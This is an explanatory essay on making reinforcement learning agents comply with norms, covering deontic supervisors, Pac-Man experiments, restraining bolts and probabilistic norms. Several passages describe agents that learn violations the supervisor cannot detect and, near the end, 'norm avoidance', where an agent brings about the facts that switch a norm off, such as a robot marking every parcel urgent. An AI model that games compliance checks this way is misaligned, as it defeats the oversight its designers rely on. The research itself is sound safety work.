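For the hospital robot, the supervisor gives the expected answers in the first two cases. In Case A it removes S and Q, and the robot takes the lobby because that has a higher learned value than waiting. In Case B only S remains. The designer can enter the permission n4 as a defeater, a rule that blocks a prohibition without requiring anything. This solves a problem that Nu-BDI and the action-checking layer had. If the hospital later adds "no vehicles in sterile areas" and doesn't rank it above n4, the permission also blocks the new prohibition, and an authorised robot may still use the corridor.

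In Case C the supervisor falls back on its score. For each action, it supposes that the action is obligatory and subtracts the number of norms this defeats from the number that still apply. If the designer writes n3 as a prohibition on each of the two slow routes, every option defeats one prohibition and leaves three in place, so all four score 2 and the supervisor returns them all to the policy. A robot trained for speed then squeezes past the patient. Ranking n2 above the other norms wouldn't help, because in this logic a ranking matters only between rules with contradictory conclusions, and none of these prohibitions contradicts another.

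The scoring does at least return an answer quickly, because the prover runs only once for each action.

### Vegan Pac-Man

In the version of Pac-Man that Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues used, the maze holds 97 food pellets worth 10 points each. Pac-Man loses a point at every step, gains 500 for clearing the maze and loses 500 if either of the two ghosts catches him. After he eats a power pellet, the ghosts become scared, and he can eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" norm forbids eating either ghost, and the "vegetarian" norm protects only the blue one.

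The researchers trained two policies without any norms. The "safe" policy can't tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones and avoids both, while the "hungry" policy learned to hunt scared ghosts. Each row of the table covers 100 games:

| Policy | Norm | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | none | 88% | 1,189 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
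| hungry | none | 87% | 1,504 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| safe | vegan | 89% | 1,193 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| hungry | vegan | 92% | 1,212 | 0 | 0 |
| hungry | vegetarian | 94% | 1,414 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| hungry | vegetarian, with a danger norm | 87% | 1,336 | 0 | 0.88 |

The clearest result is that the hungry policy went from eating 1.7 ghosts per game to eating none when the supervisor enforced the "vegan" norm, which forbids eating ghosts. The agent's score fell by 292 points per game, less than the 340 points those ghosts were worth, so the supervisor did little other damage to its play. The safe policy ate almost no ghosts even without the supervisor. An inspector who watched only that agent's games might conclude that it was following the norm, when it had only learned to avoid ghosts because they were dangerous.

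An earlier method by other researchers combined separately learned policies. It had the same 0.03 violations per game as the supervised safe policy and a slightly higher average score of 1,268.5. The supervisor's main advantage is its explicit norms, which a designer can read and change without retraining the agent.

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilds the supervisor around DLV, a reasoner for answer set programming, and tests it on 1,000 games. One of its norms also forbids Pac-Man from standing still where a ghost could walk into him and be eaten.

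### What the filter can't foresee

The supervisor logs every violation and the state in which it happened. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues used these logs to find out how a supervised Pac-Man could still eat a ghost. Sometimes he was trapped between two scared ghosts or in a corner, and had no compliant move left. In other cases, he ate a power pellet and a ghost in the same step. The ghost wasn't yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, so the rule against eating scared ghosts didn't apply.

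Their solution was the danger norm in the last row of the table, which keeps Pac-Man away from four places in the maze where compliance might become impossible. They report that it eliminated violations, but the drop was from one blue ghost eaten in 100 games to none, which could easily be chance. Even with no violations in 100 games, the true rate might be as high as three in 100. The supervisor can't plan ahead to avoid traps, so a person had to do that planning by reading the logs and marking the traps on the map.

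Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examines this limit in detail. The supervised policy selects

the action a in A_N(s) with the highest learned value,

where A_N(s) is the set of compliant actions in the state s or, if there are none, the set of actions that violate the fewest norms. This is the choice set of DALMAS with a learned ranking and a provision for the case where it would be empty. It has the same weakness as DALMAS, since the filter can only stop an action that is itself a violation. If the hospital robot heads for a ward at visiting time, the filter will let it enter a narrow doorway because nobody is within a metre yet. A few seconds later visitors surround it, and every move it could make violates n2. The learned values don't warn the robot either, because it learned them without any norms.

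A filter can also miss an immediate violation. Suppose the designer specifies that action a counts as b and that b is forbidden, but omits the rule that extends the prohibition to a. The 2021 version checks only whether a itself is forbidden, finds no proof and allows it. Neufeld describes a second version that tests each action by assuming the agent has taken it and then checking for an unfulfilled obligation. This catches the violation, but it usually has to run the prover several times in each state.

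### Training with the norms in force

An agent that learned under the norms might avoid the traps by itself. Neufeld first tried keeping the filter on during training, so that the agent could explore only compliant actions. This worked in perfect conditions but failed once the agent could reach situations where no action complied. In some experiments the filter had no useful effect, and in others the agent learned ways to commit violations that the supervisor didn't detect. Such an agent could learn to eat a pellet and a ghost in one step, because doing so gains 200 points and the filter doesn't block it.

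The second attempt, norm-guided reinforcement learning, gives the agent two objectives, its task and compliance, and the agent learns a separate set of values for each. The supervisor deducts points from its compliance score whenever it violates a norm. The agent can then learn that a doorway is risky, because violations tend to follow. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) introduced this method and tested it on a miniature Pac-Man with a single ghost, because its form of Q-learning couldn't handle the full game. The main norm was that Pac-Man must be benevolent, and further rules established that eating a ghost isn't benevolent.

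Neufeld concludes from a longer series of experiments that the filter and the norm-guided training are both effective but flawed, and work best together. This makes sense because training can teach an agent to keep away from traps but guarantees nothing about any particular action, while the filter checks every action but can't take later steps into account. However, the combination takes a lot of computation, because the theorem prover has to evaluate each step of the training, which may involve thousands of games.

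### Rewards for compliance and penalties for violation

Training an agent with temporal logic takes less computation, because a program can translate each formula into a small automaton before training begins. The automaton reads each step and stores only the information needed to evaluate the formula, much like the "call owed" marker in norm-aware planning. Adding the automaton's state to the agent's own state also handles norms that depend on the past.

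However, combining all the norms into one formula doesn't work. Neufeld illustrates this with a merchant who crosses a map to sell wood and ore, and who may meet bandits on the way. The merchant ought to avoid dangerous areas but, if he is in one, ought to negotiate by giving up his goods. If the formula requires him to comply with both norms, he never goes far from home, because every road to the market passes through danger. If the designer drops the first norm, the merchant walks through both dangerous areas even though he could have avoided the second. A single formula that is either true or false can't represent a small violation as better than a large one, as contrary-to-duty obligations require.

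In 2018, Kasenberg and Scheutz gave each temporal norm its own weight, so that an agent could suspend a norm when it conflicted with others. Their method needs a model of the environment, and they discussed neither permissions nor duties that follow a violation. In 2019, De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the *restraining bolt*, named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. Their method works without a model of the environment. The agent receives a formula's reward at every step where the formula's automaton records that the formula is satisfied.

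Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, show that this goes wrong with conditional norms. "If you are at a tree, don't cut wood" is satisfied whenever the merchant isn't at a tree, so he earns the reward for doing nothing in particular. In their example he gets 50 points for collecting wood or ore and 100 for each item he sells. He starts in a dangerous area, where he can either fight his way out or keep making useless attempts to escape. After 15 attempts, he loses 50 points and the game ends. Let r be the reward for compliance at each step, with a discount factor of 0.9:

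- To make him leave the tree alone, r has to be more than about 103, because the wood earns him the equivalent of that much.
- To make him go to the market instead of lingering in danger, r has to be less than about 60, because every extra step he spends there earns r.

No number satisfies both conditions. A designer who rewards this merchant enough to protect the trees gets a merchant who never does his job.

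Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan therefore reverse the method with *normative restraining bolts*, which take points away when the agent violates a norm and give none for compliance. The merchant no longer gains by lingering, so in the same example any penalty above 103 is enough. To allow an exception, the designer adds a reward that cancels the penalty. In one test, the merchant lost 100 points for cutting wood but got them back if he had no wood yet. He learned to cut wood exactly once.

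The method also handles the merchant's duties in dangerous areas. He lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and another 120 if he was attacked there and didn't give up his goods. After 5,000 rounds of training, he gave up his goods in the first area, which he couldn't avoid, and went around the second. In a third test, he had an obligation with a deadline: he had to reach the market before sunset or take a penalty of 50. He took a shorter and less profitable road. The hospital could write n3 in the same form, as an obligation to reach the ward within five minutes.

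These tests show that suitable penalties exist for three small sets of norms, but the researchers had to find them by trial and error. A large enough reward can also still outweigh a penalty. If the price of wood doubled at the market, a merchant retrained with the old penalty might cut down the trees again.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), address this by treating each norm as a separate objective and using an algorithm to choose the weights. They report that the new version also supports priorities among norms and changes to them. According to AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025), they prove that an agent that learns optimal behaviour will minimise violations over time, provided that the norms don't conflict. This guarantee restores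 much of the assurance that a penalty alone lacks. In Case C the norms do conflict, so the robot's behaviour would depend on the priorities the hospital supplied.

### Norms that hold with a given probability

Makarova and Abbas make the norm a condition on the whole policy. They write it in a logic that can state probabilities, for example

P≥0.85(¬hazard U goal)

This means that the agent has at least an 85% probability of reaching the goal without meeting a hazard first. The U stands for "until".

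Such norms become obligations in *expected act utilitarianism*, a version of Horty's dominance theory that ranks actions by their expected value. An agent ought to see to it that a condition holds if the condition holds when the agent follows an optimal policy. The car discussed earlier had no duty to avoid collisions because it couldn't guarantee that other drivers would drive safely. Under this theory, it can have a duty to avoid them with a probability of at least 99%, as long as its best policy achieves that.

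Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that the thresholds may look arbitrary but explain that engineers often derive them from the failure rates of a system's parts. A hospital could base its threshold for on-time deliveries on how often its lifts break down.

The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest value among all those that satisfy the norm. The simplest version of their algorithm works like this:

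1. Start with a policy that satisfies the norm.
2. For each state, calculate the probability of satisfying the norm from there under the current policy.
3. For each action in that state, calculate the same probability if the agent took that action first and then followed the current policy. Keep the actions that reach the threshold.
4. Switch to the action with the highest value among these, if it improves on the current one.
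5. Repeat until nothing changes.

Ordinary policy improvement is the same procedure without the third step. Makarova and Abbas prove that their procedure ends at a *local* optimum, meaning that no permitted change in a single state would improve the policy. A better policy may exist that requires changes in several states at once.

They tested it on two small problems and found the best policy for each by checking every possible one. On the first, which has four states, the algorithm also found the best policy, worth 71.05. On the second, a robot on a grid with six states, it stopped at a policy worth 26.03 when the best was worth 78.71. To avoid getting stuck at a worse policy, the algorithm can occasionally switch to a random action that passes the test. With a harder norm on the grid, to avoid a hazard, the best setting found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs. Each problem took less than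 a fifth of a second, but a real robot would have far more than six states, so nobody could check the algorithm's result against every possible policy.

The proof that every intermediate policy satisfies the norm also seems to have a gap. Suppose a hospital requires its robot to deliver on time with a probability of at least 80%. The lift works 90% of the time, and the parcel is late if it doesn't. After the lift, the robot can take a quiet route that is on time in 95% of cases, or a route past the charging station that earns more reward but is on time in only 85%. The quiet route gives an overall probability of 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%. The algorithm tests the other route from the state just after the lift, where 85% meets the 80% requirement, and switches to it. The overall probability is now 0.9 × 0.85, or about 77%, which violates the norm. A designer can prevent this by checking the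 probability from the starting state after every change.

Makarova and Abbas say they are not yet concerned with conflicts between norms. In Case C, the first step would fail because no policy satisfies n1, n2 and n3 together.

### Keeping the mission apart from the norms

The reward in this method represents only the agent's mission. Makarova and Abbas give the example of a home-care robot that has to remind someone to take medication, help them shower and prepare breakfast. The robot earns a higher reward for finishing sooner. The norms are that breakfast usually follows the shower, that medication follows breakfast except on fasting days, and that the person may linger over coffee. Encoding these norms in the same reward as speed would be difficult and error-prone.

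The separation also avoids the earlier objection that obligations derived from values are redundant. Because these norms don't come from the reward for speed, they can require the home-care robot to slow down.

This fits awkwardly with a theory in which obligations come from values. Makarova and Abbas reconcile the two by supposing that the norms come from a second, unwritten reward, so that a compliant agent maximises its mission reward among the policies that are best by the second reward. They never construct the second reward, and they admit that the idea may be circular. Deciding which courses of events deserve the higher reward would require a criterion, which would be the original norm. The algorithm doesn't need the second reward, because the formula is enough.

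So the separation settles that a duty can limit an agent's mission, but not where the duty comes from or who chose the threshold.

### Agents that learn to switch a norm off

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes π-NoCCHIO, a system in which the norms in force depend on arguments between stakeholders. It pairs a learning agent with advisors that can represent stakeholders such as a user, a manufacturer and the police. For example, a norm against speeding applies by default. An emergency is an argument against applying the norm, and evidence that the emergency is over counters that argument. A symbolic reasoner works out which arguments survive, and the agent learns from both the resulting verdicts on its behaviour and the reward for its task.

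Writing all these arguments by hand would be laborious, so Alcaraz adds an algorithm that extracts them from data. He compared its accuracy with that of a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, on several datasets. He also tested the agent in four versions of a simulated taxi environment. In three of them, he tracked its reward and violations during training under two ways of ranking its objectives.

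Alcaraz's most important addition may be the problem he calls *norm avoidance*. An agent that learns which facts defeat a norm can learn to bring those facts about. This resembles reward hacking, where an agent collects its reward without doing what the designer wanted. Alcaraz proposes ways to mitigate norm avoidance. His tests vary whether the agent or something else defeats the norm, and whether the agent can reach its goal while fully complying.

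The hospital's norms can be exploited in the same way. Suppose the robot can mark a parcel as urgent and page a nurse for authorisation. Asking for authorisation was a good idea in Case C, where the parcel really was urgent. But a robot trained for speed could learn to mark every parcel as urgent and page nurses until one agrees. It would then use the sterile corridor all day under n4, and the supervisor would find that each trip complied.
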